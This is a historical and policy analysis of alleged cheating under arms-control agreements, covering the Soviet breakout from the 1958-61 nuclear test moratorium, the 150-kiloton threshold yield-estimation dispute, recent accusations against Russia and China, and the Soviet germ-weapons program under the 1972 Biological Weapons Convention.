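"Cheating" can mean either covert violation or breakout. The case for covert violation remains weak. A Soviet delegate told the United Nations disarmament committee in 1962 that his country had carried out no underground explosion before a recent one, though his word alone proves little. The new interest in boosting could raise suspicion of small secret tests, but designers could also have made progress on paper, and the declassified parts of the Bethe report don't mention secret tests. The Soviets also tested their large weapons openly in 1961, including designs from 1958, which suggests that they had not already tested them underground.

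The case for breakout is strong. Herbert Scoville, then a CIA official, told the November meeting that Soviet design work had gone on vigorously since 1958, that the Soviets had probably been arranging the logistics since the spring of 1961, and that the heavy build-up in the Arctic had probably begun only in July. CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961) dates the final decision to late July. Its analysts thought that the military had been pressing for tests, most urgently for missile defense, and that Khrushchev gave way when the West stood firm in the Berlin crisis. They believed that Moscow had at first expected the Americans to resume testing and take the blame. By July or August, the Americans no longer seemed likely to do so soon.

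However, the preparations broke no promise, because nobody had agreed to let their laboratories or test sites decay. It was deceitful for Soviet negotiators to discuss a permanent ban in Geneva while crews got the test sites ready, but the Americans were preparing too. According to *For British eyes only*, a 1993 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Solly Zuckerman, then chief scientific adviser to the British Ministry of Defence, recalled that Britain had not realized that American and Soviet experts were using the pause to plan the largest test programs their countries ever carried out.

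The Americans also experimented during the moratorium. Scientists at Los Alamos carried out hydronuclear experiments, in which conventional explosives compress so little bomb material that a chain reaction barely starts, or does not start at all. *Hydronuclear experiments*, a later report from the laboratory, describes the fission energy released as slight and insignificant. The main purpose was to make sure that a bomb would not produce a nuclear explosion if a fire or crash set off its conventional explosive at a single point. The scientists found problems in some existing weapons, and could make some of the repairs only after full testing resumed.

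Whether these experiments respected the pause depends on what counts as a nuclear test. Eisenhower had said publicly that laboratory experiments would continue, and the parties had not agreed on a minimum yield. Fisk's panel treated experiments with yields of up to one ton of TNT as allowed even under a total ban, and thought both sides could use them to improve their tactical weapons. The American analysts of 1959 likewise expected Soviet laboratories to make some progress with small amounts of nuclear material, but this was a prediction, not a report of experiments they had detected. The present dispute over low-yield tests also involves uncertainty about what counts as a test.

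### How fast the United States could respond

The Soviets may have gained an advantage by being readier to resume testing, even if they gained none by cheating. American readiness had declined. Between June 1960 and early 1961, the Nevada site's budget funded research on detecting tests but not readiness to resume them. In the Pacific, the armed forces put the proving ground into caretaker status and reduced the task force that had tested there.

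On 5 September 1961, after the third Soviet test, Kennedy ordered the resumption of underground nuclear tests, saying he had no other choice (Kennedy, 1961, *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*). "They had spit in our eye three times," he told his ambassador to the United Nations. He wanted the first American test to be bigger than the first Soviet one, which had yielded about 100 kilotons. The Atomic Energy Commission could not arrange a large test that quickly, and the one it held on 15 September yielded 2.6 kilotons.

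Atmospheric tests took much longer to resume, starting on 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet series began. The delay was due partly to lost readiness and partly to Kennedy's reluctance. On 3 September 1961 he and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had offered Khrushchev an immediate ban on atmospheric tests, and Khrushchev had refused. In the autumn Kennedy authorized preparations but put off a final decision. He announced the series on 2 March 1962 and, with Macmillan, still tried in April to get a treaty that would make it unnecessary. The Joint Chiefs still concluded that a pause must not slow the American response, and in 1963 they made readiness to resume testing one of their conditions for accepting a partial test ban.

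Kennedy's advisers disagreed about whether atmospheric tests were needed. The Joint Chiefs said the military urgently needed them (*Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, September 29*), while his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, saw no critical military need (*Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*). At a summit in Bermuda in December, American and British experts took a middle position, judging that the United States still had the overall advantage but might lose it in two or three years if it alone did not test in the atmosphere. On that estimate, Kennedy had time for a few months of diplomacy.

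After the moratorium ended, Britain tested underground in Nevada and let the United States use Christmas Island in the Pacific for its tests. In *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962* (2026), a Historical Journal article based on British archives, Moore finds that the British government was very reluctant to resume testing. Neither its military nor its atomic scientists lobbied hard for tests. Ministers cited technical necessity because it was convenient, but their real reason was to support the United States. A government's claim that a rival's tests forced it to test as well is therefore weak evidence that the rival gained anything important.

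### What the Soviets gained

Without the moratorium, both countries would probably have kept testing through 1959 and 1960. The Soviets might have learned a year or two earlier some of what they learned from their tests in autumn 1961, and they would have had more American tests to study. The Americans would have had nearly three more years of results, and those who believed, as the Joint Chiefs did, that vigorous testing could preserve American superiority had reason to regret losing them. Both expert panels expected open testing to bring the two countries to roughly the same level. If they were right, the moratorium delayed Soviet progress at least as much as American progress.

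Breaking out of the moratorium gave the Soviets nearly eight months in which they alone could learn from tests in the atmosphere, an advantage they would not have had in an open race. The CIA thought it very unlikely that new designs from the series could become usable weapons within the next few months, though the Soviets might have wanted to check untested weapons already in their stockpile. The CIA thought Soviet needs were most urgent in missile defense, but American analysts concluded in April 1962 that a breakthrough there was unlikely and that the United States could counter a defensive system with decoys. In July 1962 Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara advised Kennedy that a complete test ban would probably favor the United States, which was still ahead in compact high-yield weapons.

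The political results were mixed. The White House (1961) called the Soviet announcement "a form of atomic blackmail", and CIA analysts agreed that Moscow wanted to frighten the West into concessions over Berlin. They also thought Moscow had timed the announcement just before a conference of neutral countries in Belgrade, hoping these countries would press Washington to negotiate. In their view, the outcome of the conference tended to bear this out. But later that autumn the UN General Assembly urged the Soviet Union not to explode its 50-megaton bomb and endorsed a test ban with the kind of verification that Washington and London wanted.

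The resumption also made another informal pause much harder to arrange. When several countries proposed one in the General Assembly that autumn, Spain's delegate replied that there was no guarantee a country that had "broken the previous moratorium" with tests "prepared in secret" would observe a new one (United Nations). In November the Soviet Union proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and an open-ended moratorium on underground tests, with no inspections. The United States and Britain rejected the proposal.

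## Nuclear test treaties since 1963 and the accusations of cheating

The nuclear powers set off a record 178 bombs in the year after the moratorium collapsed, according to Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (2003). In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow to try for a complete ban. Khrushchev ruled out even one inspection on Soviet soil because he thought inspectors would spy. Monitors still needed site visits to identify small underground tests, so the negotiators left underground testing out of the ban. In ten days they agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor from outside the other's territory. The three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August.

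Edward Teller warned that the treaty would freeze an advantage the Soviets had won with their recent tests. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were also uneasy and set conditions for their support, known as the safeguards. Kimball and Boese write that Kennedy promised them aggressive underground testing and more money for the weapons laboratories. The Chiefs also wanted readiness to resume atmospheric tests and better means of detecting violations. In 1964 and 1965, Washington secretly arranged to help Britain set up monitoring stations in places including Mauritius, Pakistan and Fiji, according to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013).

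The safeguards were meant to keep a complying state from losing its skills, and they worked. American designers kept testing underground for almost three decades. The disadvantage Teller predicted did not appear either, since the Soviet Union never built a missile defense that could have stopped a large American attack. But the treaty ended most radioactive fallout without doing much to slow weapons development on either side, so it provides little evidence about what happens when an agreement does stop a leader's program.

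*Trump's Nuclear Test Would Risk Everything to Gain Nothing* (Canfil, 2020) describes an archival report prepared for two Kennedy officials, Harold Brown at the Pentagon and William Foster, head of the new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The report assumed that the Soviets would certainly cheat and that monitors would miss any test below 20 kilotons, but it still concluded that a test ban was in the American interest. It reasoned that secret tests might end the American lead in battlefield weapons, but that differences in quality mattered little there because either side could use a bigger bomb. In long-range weapons, a ban would slow the Soviets down, while free testing would probably let them catch up. Canfil uses the report to explain the 1963 treaty, although that treaty allowed underground tests, which would have been cheating only under a complete ban.

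Both superpowers broke the 1963 treaty in a minor way. It forbade any explosion that spread radioactive debris beyond the tester's borders, and underground tests sometimes leaked. In January 1965 the US Air Force collected debris in the Far East from a Soviet test, and the Soviet ambassador denied that any had left the country. In December 1970 an American test called Baneberry sent up a cloud 8,000 feet high, and Canada detected the particles. The two governments tacitly agreed not to publicize such leaks. Neither side gained a military advantage from them, though they would all count in a simple tally of violations.

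France and China had not signed the 1963 treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The Pentagon ran a secret program to collect data on weapons effects from the French tests in the Pacific. In 1972, State Department officials objected that this amounted to taking part in the tests, but Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, overruled them.

### The 150-kiloton limit

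Nixon and Brezhnev signed the next test treaty, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, on 3 July 1974. They had hoped to agree on missiles at that summit and needed something else to show for it. The treaty set the limit of 150 kilotons, and *The Politics of Verification* (Van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes how the American side arrived at that number. Fred Iklé, who had asked in 1961 what a state should do after it detects a violation, now ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and recommended 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Overnight, word came that the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, insisted on at least 150, and Kissinger raised the offer.

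Monitors outside the Soviet Union could have verified compliance with any of the three limits, so verification doesn't explain why the higher number was chosen. That number interfered least with American weapons programs. The treaty also removed a possible Soviet advantage, because the Soviets could test bombs of several megatons on a remote Arctic island, while large explosions in Nevada damaged buildings in Las Vegas.

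The limit took effect only in 1976. Until then, both sides could test the large warheads they wanted for their next generation of missiles, and the American warheads tested had two to seven times the yield that the limit would later permit. The director of the Livermore weapons laboratory later testified that these tests had supplied the data for the MX and Trident II warheads, and that he normally assumed the Soviets had done the same. This affects how to judge the later accusations, because a state that already has its high-yield data gains little by cheating on a high-yield limit.

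### How geology made legal tests look illegal

A seismometer records how much the ground moves, and analysts need two steps to get from there to kilotons. They start with the P wave, a pressure wave that travels through the body of the Earth and usually arrives first. From it they calculate a magnitude:

m = log(A/T) + C

Here A is the largest ground movement in the first few seconds of the wave, T is the length of one cycle, and C corrects for distance. The logarithm is to base 10, so each whole step in magnitude means ten times as much movement. Analysts average the magnitude over many stations, then convert it into a yield using a curve based on explosions of known yield.

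The American curve came from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the seismic energy. The main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that transmits it well. The same bomb therefore registers more strongly when tested in Kazakhstan, and an analyst who uses the Nevada curve will overestimate its yield. American officials had an early warning of this in 1965, when they set off an 80-kiloton bomb on an Alaskan island and the Nevada curve gave its yield as 300 kilotons.

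Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give formulas for both sites, with the yield Y in kilotons:

Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Suppose the Soviets test a bomb of exactly 150 kilotons, the legal limit, in Kazakhstan. The logarithm of 150 is about 2.18, so the magnitude is 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18, or about 6.08. An analyst who puts 6.08 into the Nevada formula gets a log Y of about 2.67, which is 467 kilotons, about three times the limit.

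The remedy is to subtract the difference between the two sites, known as the bias, before using the Nevada curve. At 150 kilotons the two formulas differ by 0.40 magnitude units. The estimated yield depends heavily on how much of that the analyst subtracts.

| Bias correction | Apparent yield of a legal 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan |
|---|---|
| None | 467 kilotons |
| Half (0.20) | 265 kilotons |
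| Full (0.40) | 150 kilotons |

The American government kept its own coefficients secret, so these figures show the size of the problem but not the numbers officials saw. Still, the middle row resembles what happened. When the limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force's monitoring center began reporting Soviet tests well over 150 kilotons, and the Carter administration later protested in private. In 1977 the center's scientific panel unanimously agreed that the estimates needed a correction, but it recommended one about half as large as the seismic data suggested, to be sure it didn't underestimate Soviet tests.

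That is a reasonable choice for a military planner who fears missing a violation more than raising a false alarm. But officials mistakenly treated the cautious figure as the best estimate and based accusations of cheating on it.

### The accusations of the 1980s

From 1981 to 1990 the executive branch repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the limit. Some of its witnesses also misdescribed the random error that remains after correcting for bias. Seismologists at the time considered their method accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of readings of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore actually have been 300. They added that violations at 300 to 450 kilotons would matter militarily, because most Soviet long-range missiles by then carried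 warheads of around 500 kilotons.

A country could not have relied on that error to hide cheating. Van der Vink and Paine point out that a 300-kiloton test would be measured at 150 kilotons or less only about once in 40 times, and would be just as likely to be measured at 600 or more. The chance that two such tests would both escape notice was about 1 in 1,600. Seismologists could also have reduced the error by combining several kinds of waves. Three independent methods, each accurate to a factor of two, are together accurate to a factor of 1.5.

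Several seismologists disputed the charges, including Jack Evernden of the US Geological Survey, who had explained the regional bias to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in a 1977 report, ten years before he and Marsh published their criticism. Experts at Livermore, which designed nuclear weapons and had no interest in a stricter ban, found that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with a 150-kiloton limit. About ten of more than 200 Soviet tests were estimated at above 150 kilotons, but when analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many were over the limit. If a country tests right up to a limit, the estimates for roughly half of its largest tests will be slightly above it.

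The head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told Congress in June 1988 that the evidence of Soviet violations had grown stronger. When asked to explain, he treated uncertainty about compliance as evidence of violations, saying that the United States called violations likely because it could not yet verify beyond reasonable doubt that the Soviets were complying.

Washington was partly responsible for the uncertainty. Once the treaty was ratified, the two sides were to exchange data on tests of known yield, which would have shown how large the bias was. But some senators would not ratify it because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields. The White House also rejected a congressional proposal for 12 seismic stations inside the Soviet Union, while complaining that seismologists had no data from there.

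The Reagan administration wanted a different method, called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten meters from the bomb, the expanding shock wave crushes the cable, and they calculate the yield from how fast the cable shortens. CORRTEX was accurate to a factor of about 1.3 in favorable conditions, but Congress's technical advisers concluded that well-calibrated seismology could do nearly as well. CORRTEX also could not detect secret tests, because the monitors have to know in advance where the bomb will be. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, wrote in 1988 that some in the government saw this as an advantage, because time spent on a method that could not verify a complete test ban helped them stave off such a ban.

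Van der Vink and Paine think this was the real purpose of the dispute. They were not neutral, since Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that favored a complete ban and had set up its own seismic stations around the Soviet test site in 1986. But Gaffney, who was on the other side, gives an account that agrees with theirs.

In 1988 the two governments measured each other's explosions in a joint experiment. Soviet scientists came to Nevada to observe the CORRTEX method, which put the American bomb's yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, according to press reports. The Soviet news agency TASS announced that CORRTEX had shown an American "violation", while distant Soviet seismometers, which Washington distrusted, had measured a legal 140. American officials replied that the test was clearly under the limit. They were probably right, since the excess was well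 within the method's margin of error. The Soviet Union had been asking for the same allowance for measurement error for a decade.

After that, the government softened the charge. Its 1990 report to Congress dropped the words "likely violation" and said that "past evidence suggested" some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. The negotiators finished new protocols with on-site measurement, and on 25 September 1990 the Senate approved the treaty unanimously. No one had shown that the Soviets exceeded the limit deliberately or gained anything from exceeding it.

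### From 150 kilotons to zero

During this dispute, the Soviet Union also stopped testing on its own in August 1985 and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined. Reagan declined, and the Soviets resumed testing in February 1987. Despite the 19-month pause, the Soviet Union carried out 61 underground tests between 1984 and 1987, compared with 62 by the United States, because it tested more frequently in the remaining months.

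The long halt that followed has held up much better. The last Soviet test was in 1990 and the last American one in 1992, and France and China stopped in 1996. That September the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. It is still not in force because it lacks ratification from nine of the named states that must ratify it, including the United States and China. Russia ratified it but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted parity with the United States. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that a 179th country ratified the treaty in 2026 and that Moscow blames Washington for keeping it out of force.

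The treaty doesn't define a nuclear explosion. During the negotiations, the Natural Resources Defense Council's *Hydronuclear Testing or a Comprehensive Test Ban?* warned that leaving the term undefined was deliberate American policy. If any other country carried out hydronuclear tests, the tiny experiments that Los Alamos had run during the moratorium, the United States planned to read the treaty as allowing them. The council feared that one country's small tests would encourage other countries to run their own.

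The American government has since taken a stricter position, known as "zero yield". It holds that the negotiators agreed to ban any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, as Rusten (2026) explains in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*. A chain reaction is supercritical when each round of splitting atoms causes more splits than the last. Subcritical experiments, in which the reaction dies out, are allowed. The United States, Russia and China all still do weapons work at their old test sites.

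Schelling liked "no tests" as a rule because outsiders can easily see whether a state is keeping it. That is true for tests of ordinary bombs, but not for the smallest experiments. Subcritical and slightly supercritical experiments both use chemical explosives, and a distant seismometer cannot show whether the nuclear material went supercritical.

Most of the accusations against Russia fall in this range. In 2019 the head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to zero yield, and the State Department has since accused it, in compliance reports, of very small nuclear tests. Russia denies this, and Washington has not published evidence that would let outsiders check. The charge could be true, but the monitoring network was not built to confirm or rule out tests this small.

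### The charge against China

The accusation against China is more specific. In the Geneva speech of February 2026, DiNanno said that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests and had prepared for others with planned yields in the hundreds of tons. He dated one test to 22 June 2020 and said that China had used decoupling to hide its tests. Eleven days after the speech, another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a monitoring station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event on the day of the alleged test. The Chinese foreign ministry called the allegations "outright lies" and accused Washington of inventing an excuse to resume its own tests.

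The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization runs a worldwide monitoring network, although the treaty is not in force. Its head, Robert Floyd, at first said that the network had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test at the time. After Yeaw spoke, Floyd added that it had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart. The network can identify nuclear tests equivalent to about 500 tons of TNT or more. These events were far smaller, so the data could not show what caused them. Rusten puts both more than 100 kilometers from the edge of the old Chinese test site at Lop Nur, though such faint events are hard to locate precisely.

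A nuclear test or an ordinary industrial blast could produce a magnitude of 2.75. The Kazakhstan formula, applied well below the yields it was designed for, gives about five tons of TNT for a bomb packed tightly in rock. A bomb of several hundred tons in a large cavity could produce the same reading, which would fit the American account. Mining companies and builders around the world set off blasts of 100 to 1,000 tons thousands of times a year, usually as a rapid series of smaller charges, which produces a much weaker seismic signal than a single explosion. Khalturin and colleagues estimate that a blast of several hundred tons would often register at about this magnitude. Washington may have other intelligence, but the public seismic record is not enough to confirm or rule out the charge against China.

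An inspection might have helped. The treaty allows short-notice inspections only once it is in force, and neither the accuser nor the accused has ratified it. The 150-kiloton dispute was similar, since the data that could have resolved it would be available only after ratification, which the dispute was delaying.

### Talk of resuming tests

The accusations have become part of an argument for American testing. On 29 October 2025 President Trump wrote that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". Within days the energy secretary said this meant tests without a nuclear explosion. Putin told his military to develop options for resuming Russian tests, and his spokesman said Russia would keep to the moratorium unless the United States broke it. That autumn, for the first time, the United States voted against the General Assembly's yearly resolution supporting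 the treaty. It was the only country to do so.

The question was still open a year later. At the end of August 2026 the UN's disarmament chief warned that if any country resumed testing, others could follow. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reported that Russia and China still denied Trump's accusations. On 30 September the NNSA (2026), the agency that runs the American weapons laboratories, repeated the charge against China and announced that it had set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to recognize a decoupled nuclear test. By early December there had been no public report of an American nuclear test.

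Washington has also been pressing China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, Atwood and Winkie reported in October (*US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, 2026). Visits to test sites would be directly relevant to the dispute. Rusten proposes that the nuclear powers also install neutron detectors there, which could show whether an experiment produced a self-sustaining chain reaction. The head of NNSA suggested a similar idea in 2023. Rusten wants such voluntary measures because they could begin before the treaty enters into force.

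### What undetected tests could be worth

If Russia or China has cheated, what it gained depends mostly on the size of the tests. The Natural Resources Defense Council concluded that hydronuclear tests, which release nuclear energy equivalent to at most about two kilograms of TNT, can help a country assess the safety of its existing bombs and develop simple fission weapons. They are a poor guide to how a new hydrogen bomb would perform, because they are far too small to start any fusion. Russia has had advanced hydrogen bombs for decades, so such tests would probably add little to what it knows.

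In 2012, a committee of the US National Academies judged that Russia and China probably could not field strategic weapons that went beyond their past testing experience without several tests of more than a kiloton. Monitors would probably detect those tests, even if the tester tried to hide them. The committee also thought the United States would not have to resume testing in response to smaller advances, because it already had weapons at least as capable or could build them from designs it had tested.

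The charge against China falls between these two cases. A test of 200 tons is 100,000 times as large as the biggest hydronuclear test, so the reassuring conclusions about hydronuclear tests don't apply. China also tested much less than the United States or the Soviet Union before 1996 and therefore has more to learn. If it has run a series of tests in the hundreds of tons, it may have learned something useful about smaller or lighter weapons. How useful depends on the number and purpose of the tests, and the public accusations include neither.

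But even a real Chinese gain has to be compared with what China would have learned without the moratorium, when it could have tested openly at any yield, without digging large cavities or keeping explosions small. Rusten thinks China would gain far more from a general return to testing than the United States or Russia would. Experts who spoke to Losey (2025), in *Experts*, likewise expected that if Washington resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. Fisk's panel reasoned similarly about the Soviets in 1961. Monitoring has improved a great deal since then. Kennedy's officials were prepared to accept undetected tests of up to 20 kilotons, about 40 times the size that the international network can now identify, though a cheat could still use decoupling to hide explosions somewhat above that size.

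The best reply to this comparison is Dodge's claim that the United States has lost its skill at making new warheads because of the test halt. If that is true, the halt has hurt the United States whether or not anyone cheated. The secretaries of energy and defense have certified every year since 1996 that the country has no technical need to resume testing. This is good evidence that the existing bombs work, but weaker evidence of how quickly American designers could produce a new one.

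## The Soviet germ-weapons program under the 1972 ban

No case is stronger evidence that rivals exploit restraint than the Soviet germ-weapons program. The Soviet Union helped write the 1972 treaty banning germ weapons, signed it, and then secretly ran the largest germ-weapons program in history. This was a large and clear violation, whereas most of the disputed nuclear tests were either close to a legal limit or too small for instruments to identify.

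### A ban without inspectors

The restraint began on 25 November 1969, when President Nixon announced that the United States would unilaterally give up biological weapons, which use germs to sicken or kill people, livestock or crops. According to *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the American program had just come to fruition after 25 years of work. In February 1970 Nixon extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Over three years the United States destroyed its whole stockpile, with American and foreign reporters watching, but it continued research on defenses. American officials described the weapons as unpredictable and of little military use.

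Nixon signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it took effect on 26 March 1975, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. Article I forbids members ever to develop, produce or keep germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. Article II requires them to destroy what they have or convert it to peaceful use. The ban therefore depends heavily on purpose. The equipment for growing dangerous bacteria can look much the same whether a laboratory is working on a vaccine or a weapon.

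The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In the simple model of inspection, the chance of detection was close to zero, so cheating made sense for any government that saw some value in the weapons. The US government saw very little, which made it easier to accept a treaty it could not verify. But the Soviet government, whose opinion mattered more, saw greater value in the weapons.

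### Biopreparat

The fullest history is *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas (2012). Because Russia keeps the official archives closed and has made it a crime to disclose information about the program, they interviewed about a dozen of its former scientists and dozens of other people over about a decade. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) later tried to reconstruct how Moscow decided on the program. None of the scientists had a high enough clearance to have first-hand knowledge of this, so the evidence is much better on what the program did than on why Soviet leaders wanted it.

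The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s the work had stalled. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko, with Stalin's backing, had suppressed Soviet genetics for a generation, and many senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made germ weapons unnecessary. According to Igor Domaradskij, a scientist in the program, the military command considered ending it.

Sometime between 1969 and 1971, the Soviet leadership decided to rebuild the program around genetic engineering. A top-secret 1971 edict established Biopreparat, which looked like part of the civilian biotechnology industry but took orders from a new branch of the Defense Ministry, the 15th Directorate. The program developed weapons against people under the code name Ferment and weapons against animals and plants under the code name Ekology. The military also ran its own institutes. Because the work was about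 to become illegal, the government classified it more highly than the nuclear program.

According to one review of the Leitenberg and Zilinskas history, the Soviet program employed up to 65,000 people. That figure covers 1928 to 1992, so it doesn't show how many worked in the program at any one time under the treaty.

### Seventeen years to an admission

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Spores had escaped from a military facility, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. This explanation was hard to disprove from abroad because infected livestock do spread anthrax, and some American scientists found it plausible. One of them, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, led a team to the city in the 1990s. The team mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the facility.

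| Date | What happened | Years since the treaty took effect | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | Anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk | 4 | American questions and a Soviet denial |
| January 1984 | Washington formally reports a violation to Congress | Nearly 9 | The program continues |
| 1989 | A Biopreparat scientist defects to Britain | 14 | American and British protests, which Moscow rebuffs |
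| April 1992 | President Yeltsin confirms the program existed | 17 | An agreement in September on visits to Russian sites |

According to the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, the United States had monitored the program for decades. But in passages quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and Zilinskas call American intelligence from the 1970s "meager and often of dubious value" and that from the 1980s only somewhat better. When the United States formally accused the Soviets of violating the ban in 1984, it was also accusing them of oversized nuclear tests, on evidence that many seismologists rejected. An outsider would have had trouble telling which accusation to believe.

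Defectors supplied information that the analysts lacked. The first, Vladimir Pasechnik, left in 1989. The US and British governments protested, and internal Soviet papers in the National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show the top leadership debating how to handle the cover-up. Kanadjan Alibekov, a former senior deputy director of Biopreparat, defected in 1992.

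By then the Soviet Union had collapsed. Yeltsin admitted that it had run an offensive program in violation of the treaty, and he ordered the work to stop. In September 1992 Russia promised the United States and Britain access to its facilities. But the Defense Ministry kept its institutes running in secret, undermining both commitments, and Western experts never got into them. *Nuclear blindness*, a 1999 overview, lists what was still unknown, including the fate of the production plans and of thousands of staff. The West was by then helping to convert Biopreparat's institutes to civilian work.

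The best evidence arrived 14 years after the treaty took effect. A rival working at full speed for that long would have erased any lead of less than 14 years, even if the response to the evidence had been immediate. The Soviet government fell before anyone had seriously penalized it for the violation. The United States never rebuilt its own germ weapons in response. That was sensible if the weapons had little use, but it meant that Moscow risked little by being caught.

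### Why Moscow cheated

Soviet officials told their scientists that the Americans were cheating. Everyone from the secret laboratories whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had heard this at KGB briefings. The usual story was that Washington had closed its military laboratories and moved the work to universities and private companies. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American germ-weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories. He complained afterward that the visit had been superficial.

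It is hard to know how many Soviet leaders believed the story that the American program had continued. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the KGB and of military intelligence must have known from raw reports that it had ended. He also notes that military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to help the generals get money.

But some of those raw reports were American inventions. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) describes how Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general who secretly worked for the FBI and CIA, passed Moscow false information about American germ weapons. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this deception "a horrendous mistake" and think it may have strengthened a belief the Soviets already held. They also suggest that it "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax (quoted in *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, Bangor Daily News, 2012).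 If the false reports were convincing, intelligence chiefs with access to raw reports were not necessarily better informed than anyone else.

Powerful people in Moscow wanted the program for reasons of their own, so the deception can't be the whole explanation. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted Soviet biology to catch up with the West. He is quoted as saying that nobody in the Party leadership would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The quotation may be apocryphal, but nearly all the weapons scientists interviewed considered him the most influential person behind the new program.

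His main military ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the old program since 1954 and was defending it against colleagues who thought it useless. An American threat, real or not, helped both men make their case. Brezhnev disliked thinking about military questions and left them largely to the generals. By one account, he assured the Politburo in 1971 that "massive military programs" would continue during détente, the period of better relations with Washington. The new program suited that policy and seemed likely to stay secret.

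Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision may have encouraged the Soviet officers who saw no need for germ weapons. If so, the decision gave these skeptics a good argument, but another part of the American government was undercutting it by feeding Moscow misleading reports. Nobody can show that the skeptics would have won without the deception, but the episode is a poor test of how Moscow would have reacted if it had been sure that the Americans had stopped.

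### What the Soviets gained

The Soviet Union plainly exploited the restraint, by covert violation. It was breaking the treaty's main rule from the day the treaty took effect.

It is harder to say whether the Soviet Union gained relative to a world without an agreement. Moscow decided to expand its program before it signed the convention, and the United States had given up its weapons before signing. The treaty itself therefore required Washington to give up almost nothing beyond what Nixon had already given up. The more useful comparison is with a world in which Nixon had kept an open American program.

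The Soviet program would probably have been at least as large if the United States had continued its own. Soviet weapons planners tended to imitate American technology, and Raymond Garthoff found an archival reference to a 1967 decree that, by his account, called for Soviet preparations to match the American program. A continuing American program would also have given the Soviets more to copy. The Federation of American Scientists notes that one Soviet bomblet closely resembled an American design described in documents that the United States declassified in the 1970s. Other governments would also have had more reason to want germ weapons if the richest country in the world had kept investing in them.

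An open program would have given the West some advantages. The United States could have threatened to reply in kind, though it could already make a stronger threat with its nuclear weapons. People still designing germ weapons might have recognized signs of Soviet work sooner. Open competition might also have pushed Western governments to spend more on vaccines and protective equipment. Zilinskas judges that every NATO country was poorly prepared for a germ attack. That was probably the most serious drawback of the restraint, although governments could have done more defensive work under the treaty.

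In germ weapons alone, the Soviet Union ended up far ahead of the United States, which had none. The gap was probably wider than an open race would have produced. Whether it mattered depends on what the weapons could have done.

Leitenberg and Zilinskas say they could not establish whom the weapons were meant for or when Moscow would have used them. Zilinskas reconstructs several possible uses from his interviews. After an all-out nuclear exchange, disease could have killed survivors and slowed the American recovery. In a more limited war, germs could have disabled ports, airfields and supply depots behind the front. Many of the scientists thought the real target was China, whose huge population worried Soviet planners. All of these are educated guesses by people who were not involved in war planning.

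There is also little sign that the program produced a weapon Soviet leaders could rely on in a war with the United States. According to Leitenberg and Zilinskas, Soviet engineers never completed or tested a system for delivering germs by intercontinental missile. The Soviets developed no germ weapons for the battlefield. American researchers interviewed former Soviet military planners in the early 1990s, and the published results do not mention biological weapons, although extreme secrecy may explain the omission. Because the Soviet government denied having the weapons, it also could not use them to deter anyone.

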